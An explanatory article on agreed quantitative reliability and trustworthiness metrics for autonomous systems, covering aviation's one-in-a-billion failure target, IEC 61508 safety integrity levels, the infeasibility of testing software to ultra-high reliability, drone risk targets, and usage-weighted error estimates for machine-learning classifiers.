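# Agreed quantitative metrics for the reliability and trustworthiness of autonomous systems

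## Reliability, trustworthiness and the call for shared metrics

An autonomous system chooses its own actions toward a goal, with little human intervention, in an environment that is not fully predictable. Examples include driverless taxis, mine-inspection drones, delivery robots and software agents that carry out office work. Metrics for such systems are numbers that show engineers, regulators and the public how often a system fails, or how far people can justifiably depend on it. Many metrics exist, such as failures per flight hour and crashes per mile, but there is no common set, and researchers have been asking for one for years.

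*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), the report of a European expert committee on the ethics of AI, calls for "agreed-upon metrics for the trustworthiness of AI products and services" in the eighth of its twenty recommendations. Either a new organisation or a suitable existing one would develop the metrics. Users could then benchmark every AI product on the market, and a "trust comparison index" would appear next to the price. The committee did not specify what the index would measure, but expected it to improve public understanding and make companies compete on safety, and thought it might grow into a certification scheme. The seventh recommendation suggests compulsory liability insurance for certain classes of AI product. Premiums would then provide a monetary measure of reliability, and differences in reliability, especially among robots, would affect product prices.

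According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023), Imre Rudas and Tamás Haidegger support the idea that the verification community should agree on metrics to ensure the reliability of complex autonomous systems. The paper is paraphrasing a keynote that it credits to both of them, so the wording should not be quoted as Rudas's own. Rudas, of Óbuda University in Budapest, gave the keynote at a 2021 conference on autonomous systems, and the IEEE proceedings list it as *Verification, Trustworthiness, and Accountability of Human-driven Autonomous Systems*. The abstract posted by the IEEE Signal Processing Society opens with the remark that the field still faces major challenges after almost fifty years of work.

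The two appeals differ somewhat, although Chance and colleagues mention them in consecutive sentences as if they were one. Floridi and colleagues want a measure of trustworthiness for shoppers that covers AI products of every kind. Rudas and Haidegger, if the paraphrase is fair, want a measure of reliability for engineers that covers autonomous systems. The effort to measure reliability could succeed even if the effort to measure trustworthiness failed.

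### Reliable, trustworthy, trusted

Verification means establishing by proof, testing, simulation or monitoring that a system meets its stated requirements. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) contrasts autonomy with automation to explain why autonomous systems are harder to verify. It classes a robot in an assembly plant as automation, even if the robot works alone and intelligently, because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict everything it will do. An autonomous system makes its own decisions in surroundings its designers could not fully anticipate, so nobody can test it in every situation it will meet. The paper acknowledges that there is no universal agreement on what "autonomy" is.

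Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. Trustworthiness is a broader property. A trustworthy system does what its stakeholders may justifiably expect, and they can check that it does. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, whether or not the system is trustworthy.

A pavement robot that delivers groceries might complete 998 of every 1,000 deliveries on time and undamaged, giving it a reliability of 0.998 per delivery. But it habitually waits on dropped kerbs, where wheelchair users need to cross. It also films front gardens and uploads the footage, and its operator refuses to release the logs. None of this counts as a failure, because the robot's required function is to deliver groceries. Pedestrians and residents are also stakeholders, however, and they may reasonably object to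 what the robot does and have no means of checking it. The robot therefore has low trustworthiness despite its high reliability. Customers may still trust it, because they see only their deliveries.

The kerb problem would be an ordinary reliability failure if the operator had required the robot to "deliver without obstructing anyone". Leahy and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, turning legal, ethical and social expectations into functional requirements that engineers can verify. It works for the kerb problem but less well for the withheld logs, because a robot can behave well without outsiders being able to check that it does.

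The literature does not consistently distinguish reliability from trustworthiness. Chance and colleagues list reliability as one of eight categories of trustworthiness, and theirs is one of several competing lists. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) instead treats reliability as the overall aim and trustworthiness as one of the qualities on which it depends. Two groups could therefore both report on "reliability" and measure different things without either being mistaken. One clear advantage of the narrow, probabilistic sense of reliability is that it can be quantified.

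### What a failure rate leaves out

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or a task. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the reliability over an exposure t, meaning the probability of no failures, is e^(−λt). If the grocery robot's trips average 2 km, two failures in 1,000 deliveries is one failure per 1,000 km, and the chance of covering 100 km without a failure is e^(−0.1), about 90%.

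The choice of unit can determine which of two robots appears more reliable. Suppose one robot has two failures per 1,000 deliveries, on trips that average 2 km, and a rival has three, on trips that average 4 km. The rival fails more often per delivery but less often per kilometre, at 0.75 failures per 1,000 km against 1. A shop probably cares about deliveries and a city council about distance travelled on its pavements, so the question of which robot fails less can't be answered without specifying the unit.

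Operating conditions matter at least as much. The operational design domain is the conditions engineers design a system for, such as place, weather, speed and traffic. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates in each situation, weighted by that situation's share of use. Suppose the grocery robot fails once per 1,000 deliveries on dry pavement and 21 times per 1,000 in snow. The figures below are all for this robot, with its software unchanged.

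| Where it works | Share of deliveries in snow | Failures per 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Mild city | 5% | 2 |
| Snowy city | 40% | 9 |
| Either city, with snow excluded from the design domain | 0% | 1 |

The mild city and the snowy city have the same design domain, which includes snow, but their rates differ by a factor of 4.5. In the last row, the operator halves the mild city's rate by excluding snow from the design domain. This may be good engineering. Farrell and colleagues point out that most deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within a carefully defined domain, and that defining it is often what makes deployment safe at all. But readers can learn very little from a rate published without its design domain.

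The term "operational design domain" comes from the car industry, where roads give the operating environment a good deal of structure. Leahy and colleagues want a formal version for other settings, such as homes. Until one exists, there is no standard way to state the conditions under which a household robot's failure rate applies.

### Quantity, method and threshold

Leahy and colleagues give a sample safety requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of operation when driven in daylight on major highways. It is a good example because it specifies an event, an exposure unit, a set of conditions and a limit. People can agree on some of these and not others, so agreeing on a metric involves several separate agreements.

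People may disagree about the quantity to measure, which in this example is accidents per hour. Some might prefer to count injuries rather than accidents, or to measure per mile rather than per hour, and someone has to decide whether a scraped bumper counts as an accident.

People may agree on a quantity and still dispute how to measure it. The obvious method is to count accidents on real roads, but a single vehicle driving day and night would take about 114 years to log a million hours. Rare failures require especially large amounts of data, and Leahy and colleagues object that collecting enough means running unverified systems in public. Conventional engineering avoids this by deriving reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system so that together they deliver the required safety. If every part must work and the parts fail independently, their reliabilities multiply,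 so five parts at 99.9% and a sixth at 95% give about 94.5% for the whole. Farrell and colleagues likewise note that the least reliable component heavily influences the overall figure.

In an autonomous system, that weak part may well be the one that interprets camera images or chooses the next action, where engineers have the least practice in quantifying reliability. The type of evidence also varies between parts. It might be a mathematical proof for the planner, simulation for the camera software and physical trials for the brakes. Farrell and colleagues ask whether anyone can combine these into one quantified level of confidence, but they do not answer the question.

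The acceptance criterion is the threshold a measured value must meet before a system may be used. Two people can accept the same measurement of one accident per million hours and still disagree about whether that rate is good enough. More data won't settle the disagreement if they differ over who should bear the risk and for what benefit.

A comparison index requires less agreement than metrics that "ensure" reliability. Buyers can look at the scores and decide for themselves, so the index doesn't need a threshold, at least until it becomes a certificate. Metrics that "ensure" reliability need one from the start. However, a comparison index leaves out bystanders, who take no part in the purchase.

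### Four tests for a metric

There is little point in agreeing on a metric unless it is valid, allows comparison between systems, relies on evidence that is feasible to collect, and is hard to game.

Validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is said to measure, and even a precise, repeatable metric can lack it. Farrell and colleagues give an example from road signs. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign will stop unnecessarily, while one that mistakes it for a 30 mph limit may drive straight into a junction, but a plain accuracy score counts each as one error. They add that developers usually compute performance figures from the data they used for development and testing, which may not represent real-world conditions. For example, people carrying umbrellas may be under-represented.

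A metric is comparable only if the same number means the same thing for two different systems. The snow example doesn't meet this condition unless both operators report their design domains and profiles. Even then, the comparison may only work within a class of machine. It is hard to think of one exposure unit that would suit both a hospital triage assistant and a robot arm that grabs space debris, two of the eleven case studies that Farrell and colleagues discussed.

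Evidence is feasible if someone can obtain the data at a tolerable cost and in time to act on it. The million-hour requirement is valid and reasonably comparable, but it is not very feasible. Evidence also goes out of date when a system learns in use or gets new software, because the system is no longer quite the one the engineers measured. Leahy and colleagues therefore suggest that such systems should assess how far a change has weakened their own verification and alert their users.

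The last test is whether a developer can improve the score without improving the system, for example by narrowing the design domain or having the system do less. Chance and colleagues observe that a stationary vehicle does no harm, so a self-driving car can score very well on many safety measures by hardly moving. Farrell and colleagues similarly warn of a system that is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous. The risk should grow with the metric's importance. Floridi and colleagues hoped that companies would compete on their index, but that competition would also give companies a reason to game it.

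The tests conflict with one another. Task completion is easy to record but is a poor measure of how well a robot handles kerbs. Serious injuries are close to what people care about, but they are fortunately too rare to measure quickly.

### Where the verification community stands

Leahy and colleagues wrote their November 2024 paper on behalf of a working group of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, with members from industry, universities and government. The paper is now mainly useful as a record of what specialists thought was missing. They asked for standards for writing down ethical, legal and social requirements, ways to detect when a system's model of the world is no longer accurate, and methods to verify planning software. They noted that measures such as code coverage, the share of a program that its tests exercise, have no equivalent yet for the models on which autonomous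 systems rely. Their recommendations do not include a common reliability figure. They ordered the recommendations from nearer to longer term but declined to give dates.

They also argued that engineers should present verification results differently to users, developers, regulators and bystanders. This suggests that the working group would have found a single public score, shown beside the price, too limited, although one measurement can be presented in several ways.

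Farrell and colleagues describe the gap more directly, finding "a lack of standardisation and shared benchmarks". They say that without common evaluation frameworks it is difficult to compare approaches, measure progress or move techniques from research into practice. Their report, dated 25 June 2026, came out of a five-day workshop in June 2024, where thirty participants, most of them from universities, worked through the case studies. Some parts of the field do have benchmarks. For instance, an annual competition, VNN-COMP, collects them for tools that verify neural networks. But it ranks the tools, and its results don't show whether a given robot is reliable.

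One sub-group tried a common scale, scoring case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including how open the environment is, how complex the software is and how quickly a human would have to take over. Every case scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change, so those scores barely separated a household robot from a firefighting drone. Scores for regulation ranged more widely, from 1 to 5. The sub-group called the ratings subjective and cautioned that they are not a numerical scale, which means nobody should average them or read a 4 as twice a 2. The scores rate how demanding each setting is for verification, not how well the machine performs in it.

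The workshop's roadmap lists four deliverables for the next ten years: curated benchmark case studies, standardised terminology, standardised scoring rubrics and templates for evidence. Ten years is long for terminology but may be realistic, given the history of the terms "reliability" and "trustworthiness". The rubrics are to cover expressivity, efficiency and verifiability, among other aspects. The first two sound more like qualities of specification languages and verification tools than of deployed robots, so the community could produce all four deliverables and still have no agreed failure rate. The list also lacks an acceptance criterion. The closest item is broad regulatory acceptance, which the roadmap places more than twenty years away.

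## Failure-rate targets in aviation and industry

Aviation has had an agreed maximum failure rate for more than forty years, something the verification community still lacks. On a large passenger aircraft, any failure that would kill several people must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Refineries, railways and factories use related numerical targets, the safety integrity levels of the international standard IEC 61508. Both schemes work well for hardware, because engineers can find out how often a valve or a sensor breaks and calculate the system's failure rate from that, but they offer no way to show that complex software meets the same targets.

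### One in a billion per flight hour

The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition came from rough arithmetic for Concorde, according to an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

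Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade magazine article, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that rate is four per ten million hours, which regulators tightened to one per ten million to make flying safer. The two accounts reach the same target from starting points that differ by a factor of four, which suggests how approximate the target was.

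The equal shares were convenient, though, because a manufacturer could check one failure condition at a time without waiting for a total across the whole aircraft. That may partly explain why the number spread. The FAA took up the British approach in 1982 and brought its guidance close to Europe's during that decade. It later asked an advisory committee to work on harmonising the rule further, and in August 2024 it adopted the "hazardous" category, which the Europeans had kept throughout. The limits have not changed since the 1970s.

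| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The limits apply to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. *RA1230 Issue 6*, a former rule of the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), allowed one aircraft loss per million flying hours from all technical faults combined. A hundred civil failure conditions at 10⁻⁹ each add up to 10⁻⁷, so the military limit was closer to ten times laxer than the civil one than to the thousand times found by comparing the two figures directly. The MAA has since replaced the rule with one that, like the civil version,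 requires each deadly failure condition to be "Extremely Improbable".

The FAA does not treat the limits as goals for the accident rate, and it accepts a calculated result up to three times the catastrophic limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. A calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Except in a few narrowly defined cases, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the designer calculates it to be.

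### How engineers reach a billionth

Hardly any component fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, so designers build systems in which only several simultaneous failures would cause a catastrophe. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the catastrophe and works down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of the failures within each combination, then add the results to get the probability of the catastrophe.

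The FAA's worked example includes a combination of an active failure and a hidden one, such as the failures of a main component and its backup. The main component fails once in ten million hours, so its probability of failing on a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The backup fails four times per million hours, but mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has already failed is about 0.004. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. The design still doesn't comply, because a separate rule limits the probability of this sort of hidden failure to 0.001. Checking the backup every 250 hours would make it comply.

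Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire, a burst tyre or one careless repair could disable both components at once, and the true probability of losing both would then be far higher than the product. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to study shared causes separately, for example by examining everything installed in the same part of the aircraft.

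It does not require them to quantify pilot error, which it describes as infeasible. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. The aircraft's failure-rate figure therefore depends on an unquantified judgement about the crew.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) dates the standard to the late 1990s and describes its approach as novel for the time. Engineers had been trying to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong. Under the standard, they were to quantify the risk and reduce it until it was acceptable. Machinery, process plants and nuclear power now have their own versions of the standard.

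A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a particular safety function, not to a device or a company. An overview from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The required level depends on how much the function must reduce the risk. If a hazard would otherwise kill someone about once in ten years, a function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80, which is within the range for SIL 1, lowers this to about once in 800 years.

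Each level has two failure bands, which PR electronics, an instrument maker, sets side by side on a wall chart:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the per-demand column is for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly column is for functions that act more often or continuously. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they match for a function that faces about one demand a year.

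The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group, works through an example of an overpressure system with three pressure sensors, a controller and two shut-off valves. The system needs two of the three sensors and only one of the two valves to work. The valves are its weak point. A valve tested once a year has a probability of about 0.009 of being stuck when needed. If the two valves failed independently, both would be stuck about once in 9,000 demands. The Association assumes that 10% of failures affect both valves together, which raises the probability to about once in 950 demands. Around nine-tenths of the pair's failure probability comes from shared causes.

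With the sensors and controller added, the system fails about once in 777 demands, which is SIL 2. The Association then refines its assumptions without changing the equipment. Allowing for more shared failures among the triplicated parts lowers the figure from 777 to 717, and allowing for faults that the annual tests miss lowers it to 295. Both results are still within SIL 2, which is a good argument for using bands a factor of ten wide.

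The controller, the only part in this calculation that obviously runs software, contributes about 0.15% of the total. It looks almost perfect because the calculation counts only random hardware failures. Programming mistakes and wrong requirements cause systematic failures, which recur whenever the same circumstances do, and the formula includes no failure rate for them.

This omission matters because such mistakes are common. The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% of the primary causes lay in the specification and another 15% in design and implementation. Integrity levels were invented because of concern about systematic failures. A SIL therefore combines a numerical target for random hardware failures with required working practices for all other failures.

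### The testing limit

An alternative is to run the finished system for a long time and count its failures. At a constant failure rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). If there are no failures, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05, which is ln 20 ÷ T, or about 3/T.

Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires a failure-free test time T of about 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running continuously. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the test would have to last more than 50% longer to support the same claim. The same calculation gives the test mileage driverless cars would need to support a claimed failure rate.

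Per-demand targets are much easier to demonstrate than hourly ones. Showing that a system just meets SIL 4 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a test rig may be able to generate in weeks. The hourly version of SIL 4 takes 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years.

Hardware engineers avoid the problem by testing components separately, at failure rates high enough to observe, and multiplying the failure probabilities. Two papers argued in 1993 that software engineers can't do the same.

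In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculated that one copy of a program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

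They then asked whether testers could extrapolate from how a program improves as they remove its bugs. In one earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The most favourable of the six programs would still need 45,000 years. The remaining bugs cause failures least often, so each one takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

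Their tables show that a system needs only 1.3 years of testing if it receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. This exception does not help aviation, because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but it is why per-demand targets for shutdown systems are achievable.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating how confident an observer should be after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. An even chance of surviving another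 billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free operation first.

They did not consider the target absurd, since even a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They objected that a manufacturer might meet the target but have no way to know it until the fleet had flown for decades.

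### Redundancy, prior evidence and lower targets

Redundancy works well for hardware, so it is a natural approach to try for software. Three teams could write separate versions of a program, and the computer could use the majority output. Testers can plausibly measure a failure probability of one in a million per execution. If each version fails at that rate and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together in about three of every trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

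However, programmers do not make mistakes independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one team's version fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Without independence, the failure probability in the three-version example could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system. This seems to be a decisive argument against simple majority voting, although separate versions still improve reliability somewhat.

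In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood propose a two-channel design that avoids measuring the dependence between the channels' failures. One channel is a full-featured program with a very low failure rate, and the other is simple enough for engineers to hope, after thorough analysis, that it contains no faults. If the first fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the second is faulty, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most the product, one in ten million. This is cleverer than voting because the second figure is a degree of doubt about a program, not a failure rate. But someone has to justify the one in 1,000 figure, and no amount of operation will show whether it was right.

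A good record with similar products is a form of prior evidence. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten earlier systems and all ten turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no other information should put the probability of success on the next at 11/12, or about 92%. This is encouraging for an ordinary product but far too weak to support a failure-rate target of one in a billion, and it assumes that the eleventh system is like the other ten. They accept that combining a good record with a failure-free test would help, but only modestly.

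The remaining option is to require less reliability from software. At the time of their paper, British nuclear guidance did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to add a separate safety mechanism. Ladkin (2005) would give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. This seems the most honest of the three replies, and it is practical for a reactor shutdown system. It is less practical for an aircraft that can't fly without its computers, because a lower reliability target means accepting more crashes or doing without the software.

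### Rigour in place of a rate

Aviation regulators kept the one-in-a-billion failure-rate target for hardware but exempted software from it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and asks for "development assurance", a disciplined process meant to prevent mistakes. The process is stricter where a failure would be more serious.

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the accepted standard for aviation software. It assigns each program a level from A to E. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level D, for minor effects, has 26, and Level E has none. The objectives include tracing the code back to written requirements and reviewing the work independently. At Level C, tests must execute every statement, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if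 thrust reversers deploy only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, testers must try both conditions together and each one without the other.

DO-178C deliberately sets no failure rate for any level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its statement that methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini had quoted nearly the same words from the standard's predecessors. They considered the resulting guidelines good practice but far short of the assurance needed for a failure rate of one in a billion. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, on much the same basis. According to *Design for Validation*, the official in charge of avionics admitted that his authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

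Industrial standards also treat hardware and software differently. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes ISO 26262 as an adaptation of IEC 61508 for cars. ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by their severity, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. At grade D, random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal must stay below about 10⁻⁸ per hour. For software at grade D, the standard lists recommended methods but sets no failure rate.

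*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 "highly recommends" statistical testing when engineers validate software at SIL 4, while another part of the standard states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. The recommendation is reasonable for a shutdown system that rarely has to act, but following it for a system in continuous control would take 34,000 years of testing.

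A level of rigour probably doesn't count as a metric. Level A indicates how much harm a program could do and how much checking its developers must do, but not how often the program fails. Two Level A programs could have failure rates that differ a hundredfold even if their developers followed every rule. The levels are only a ranking, like the 0-to-5 scores from Farrell and colleagues' workshop.

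A level is certainly feasible as evidence, because auditors can check within the life of a project whether a developer met 71 objectives. Levels are also comparable within one standard. We don't know how well they measure reliability, since there is little data linking the objectives to failure rates in service. The best argument for them is that airliners are very safe, and the FAA gives airliners' service record as its reason for not changing the limits. But that record also reflects backups, maintenance and pilots, so it is hard to say how much the software process contributed.

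The level also depends on a correct severity rating. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react quickly. On two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated the software, the crews could not recover, and 346 people died. The lower rating had led to weaker requirements, which careful coding could not have corrected.

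These levels arguably measure effort rather than reliability. That probably made them easier to agree on, since a developer can promise to do the work but nobody can promise a failure rate of one in a billion.

### Drones and the people below

Small drones carry no passengers, so a crash may harm nobody. SORA, a risk assessment method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, therefore sets a target of no more than one death among people on the ground per million flight hours. The tolerable crash rate depends on where the drone flies.

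Suppose a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, each crash would kill 0.01 people on average, so a limit of one death per million flight hours allows the operator to lose control once in 10,000 hours. Over farmland with one person per square kilometre, the same limit allows a loss of control once in ten hours. SORA simplifies this calculation into classes, adds a separate assessment of the danger to other aircraft, and assigns one of six assurance levels. The tolerable rate of losing control falls tenfold with each level, from once in ten flight hours to once in a million.

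An airliner's target is the same wherever it flies, whereas a drone's target applies to a particular operation, so an operator can meet it by choosing a route over fewer people. That would be gaming if the aim were to measure the drone, but the aim here is to put fewer people at risk. The method therefore includes bystanders, whom an index for shoppers would leave out.

The targets also become feasible to test. By the 3/T rule, the farmland flight needs 30 failure-free hours and the town flight needs 30,000, which a fleet of a hundred drones could log in 300 hours each. Operators mostly satisfy SORA by meeting a list of safety objectives at a set level of robustness, so much of the evidence is still about rigour. The calculation also needs a good estimate of how many people are outdoors and exposed, which adds a source of error.

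The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's regulator, EASA, plans to apply the long-standing failure-rate target of 10⁻⁹ per hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning fits badly into this arrangement. DO-178C relies on engineers tracing each piece of code to a requirement, but a trained network gets its behaviour from data, and its individual weights don't correspond to requirements. Fisher and colleagues observed in 2020 that most existing standards barely cover autonomy or uncertainty, if at all.

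EASA has published the most detailed proposals for regulating machine learning. It issued a concept paper in March 2024, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. Applicants would have to show how they manage training data, test the model and keep people in charge. They would choose their own performance measures for the model, since EASA did not propose a failure rate for it, but the aircraft function that uses the model would still have to meet the usual safety target.

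The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety doesn't set a failure-rate target either. It distinguishes models that developers freeze before approval from models that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. In 2025, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was still drafting a common standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Like DO-178C, it is a standard for the development process.

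Industry is also revising IEC 61508, and the third edition brings AI into scope. The catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3* from DPS, Albania's standards body, shows the software part entering formal approval in June 2026. The new edition sorts AI software into three classes. Existing safety methods are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional ones, and Class III has no adequate methods yet.

The IEC 61508 drafts don't seem to agree on which classes of AI to cover. One draft posted by BSI, the British standards body, covers Class I, and Class II in combination with a separate technical specification. BSI's draft of the software part also lists Class III. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a catalogue summary of the changes to the first part, describes the new material on AI as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance. According to a note in the first of the two BSI drafts,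 integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the algorithms.

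## Reliability figures for machine-learning components

Regulators have not set a failure-rate target for trained models, but reliability researchers have a method for estimating how often image classifiers, which label camera images, fail in use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next image, given how often each kind of image occurs in use. This is the classifier's equivalent of a shutdown system's probability of failure per demand.

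### Weighting errors by use

The method divides all possible inputs into regions and weights the classifier's error rate in each region by that region's share of use, as in the grocery robot's snow example. The overall probability of error is the sum of wᵢ × eᵢ, where wᵢ is region i's share of use and eᵢ is the error rate there. Together, the shares form the operational profile.

Suppose a car's classifier works in three conditions. The last two columns show what happens if it moves to a place with more glare.

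| Condition | Error rate | Share of inputs | Contribution | Share with more glare | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00009 | 88% | 0.000088 |
| Rain | 0.001 | 9% | 0.00009 | 9% | 0.00009 |
| Glare | 0.05 | 1% | 0.0005 | 3% | 0.0015 |
| Overall | | | 0.00068 | | about 0.0017 |

The same component has an error probability 2.5 times higher in the second location than in the first. In the first location, glare makes up 1% of the inputs and causes 74% of the errors. Removing every error in clear weather would lower the overall error probability there only to 0.00059, while halving the error rate in glare would lower it to 0.00043.

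The frequency of rare conditions is also the hardest to estimate. If engineers logged 1,000 images and found glare in 10, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The overall figure could then be from 0.0004 to 0.0011, even if all three error rates were exact.

An error probability per image also doesn't convert easily into failures per hour. At ten images a second, a probability of 0.00068 gives about 24 mislabelled images an hour. The definition treats successive inputs as independent, but neighbouring video frames look alike, so the errors probably come in runs. A car's planning software might safely ignore 24 isolated errors but not 24 in a row.

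### Smaller regions

"Glare" covers many different images, and the classifier may handle some much better than others, so Dong and colleagues use far smaller regions. They demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, the rail company, in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The classifier has to give each point one of two labels, which could stand for a red and a green light.

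They first find that the shortest distance between two data points with different labels is 0.004013. They then cut the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, so that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. They smooth the data points into a continuous density to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. They run the classifier on random points in each cell and count the wrong labels to estimate the error rate there. Finally, they multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the results and calculate an upper confidence bound.

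The researchers need to know the correct label for a cell to count the wrong ones. If the cell contains labelled data, they use that label. If its data points have conflicting labels, they count the whole cell as wrong. If the cell is empty, they use the label the classifier gives most often there.

The full method makes seven assumptions, and Dong and colleagues are candid about how they can fail:

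| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, which the data reveal | Later data may show a shorter distance, so engineers have to redraw the cells |
| The data represent actual use | Developers often collect similar amounts of data for each class, however rare it is in use |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | The cells may be too large |
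| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | It may be wrong throughout some cells |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Lighting and other natural variation may favour part of it |
| The estimates are independent of one another | This is hard to justify and mainly keeps the mathematics manageable |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from checking only a sample of regions | The estimates of use and error may also be poor |

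They tried the method on the Siemens data and on two similar artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense:

| Dataset | Error on test data | Average error over cells, unweighted | Error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

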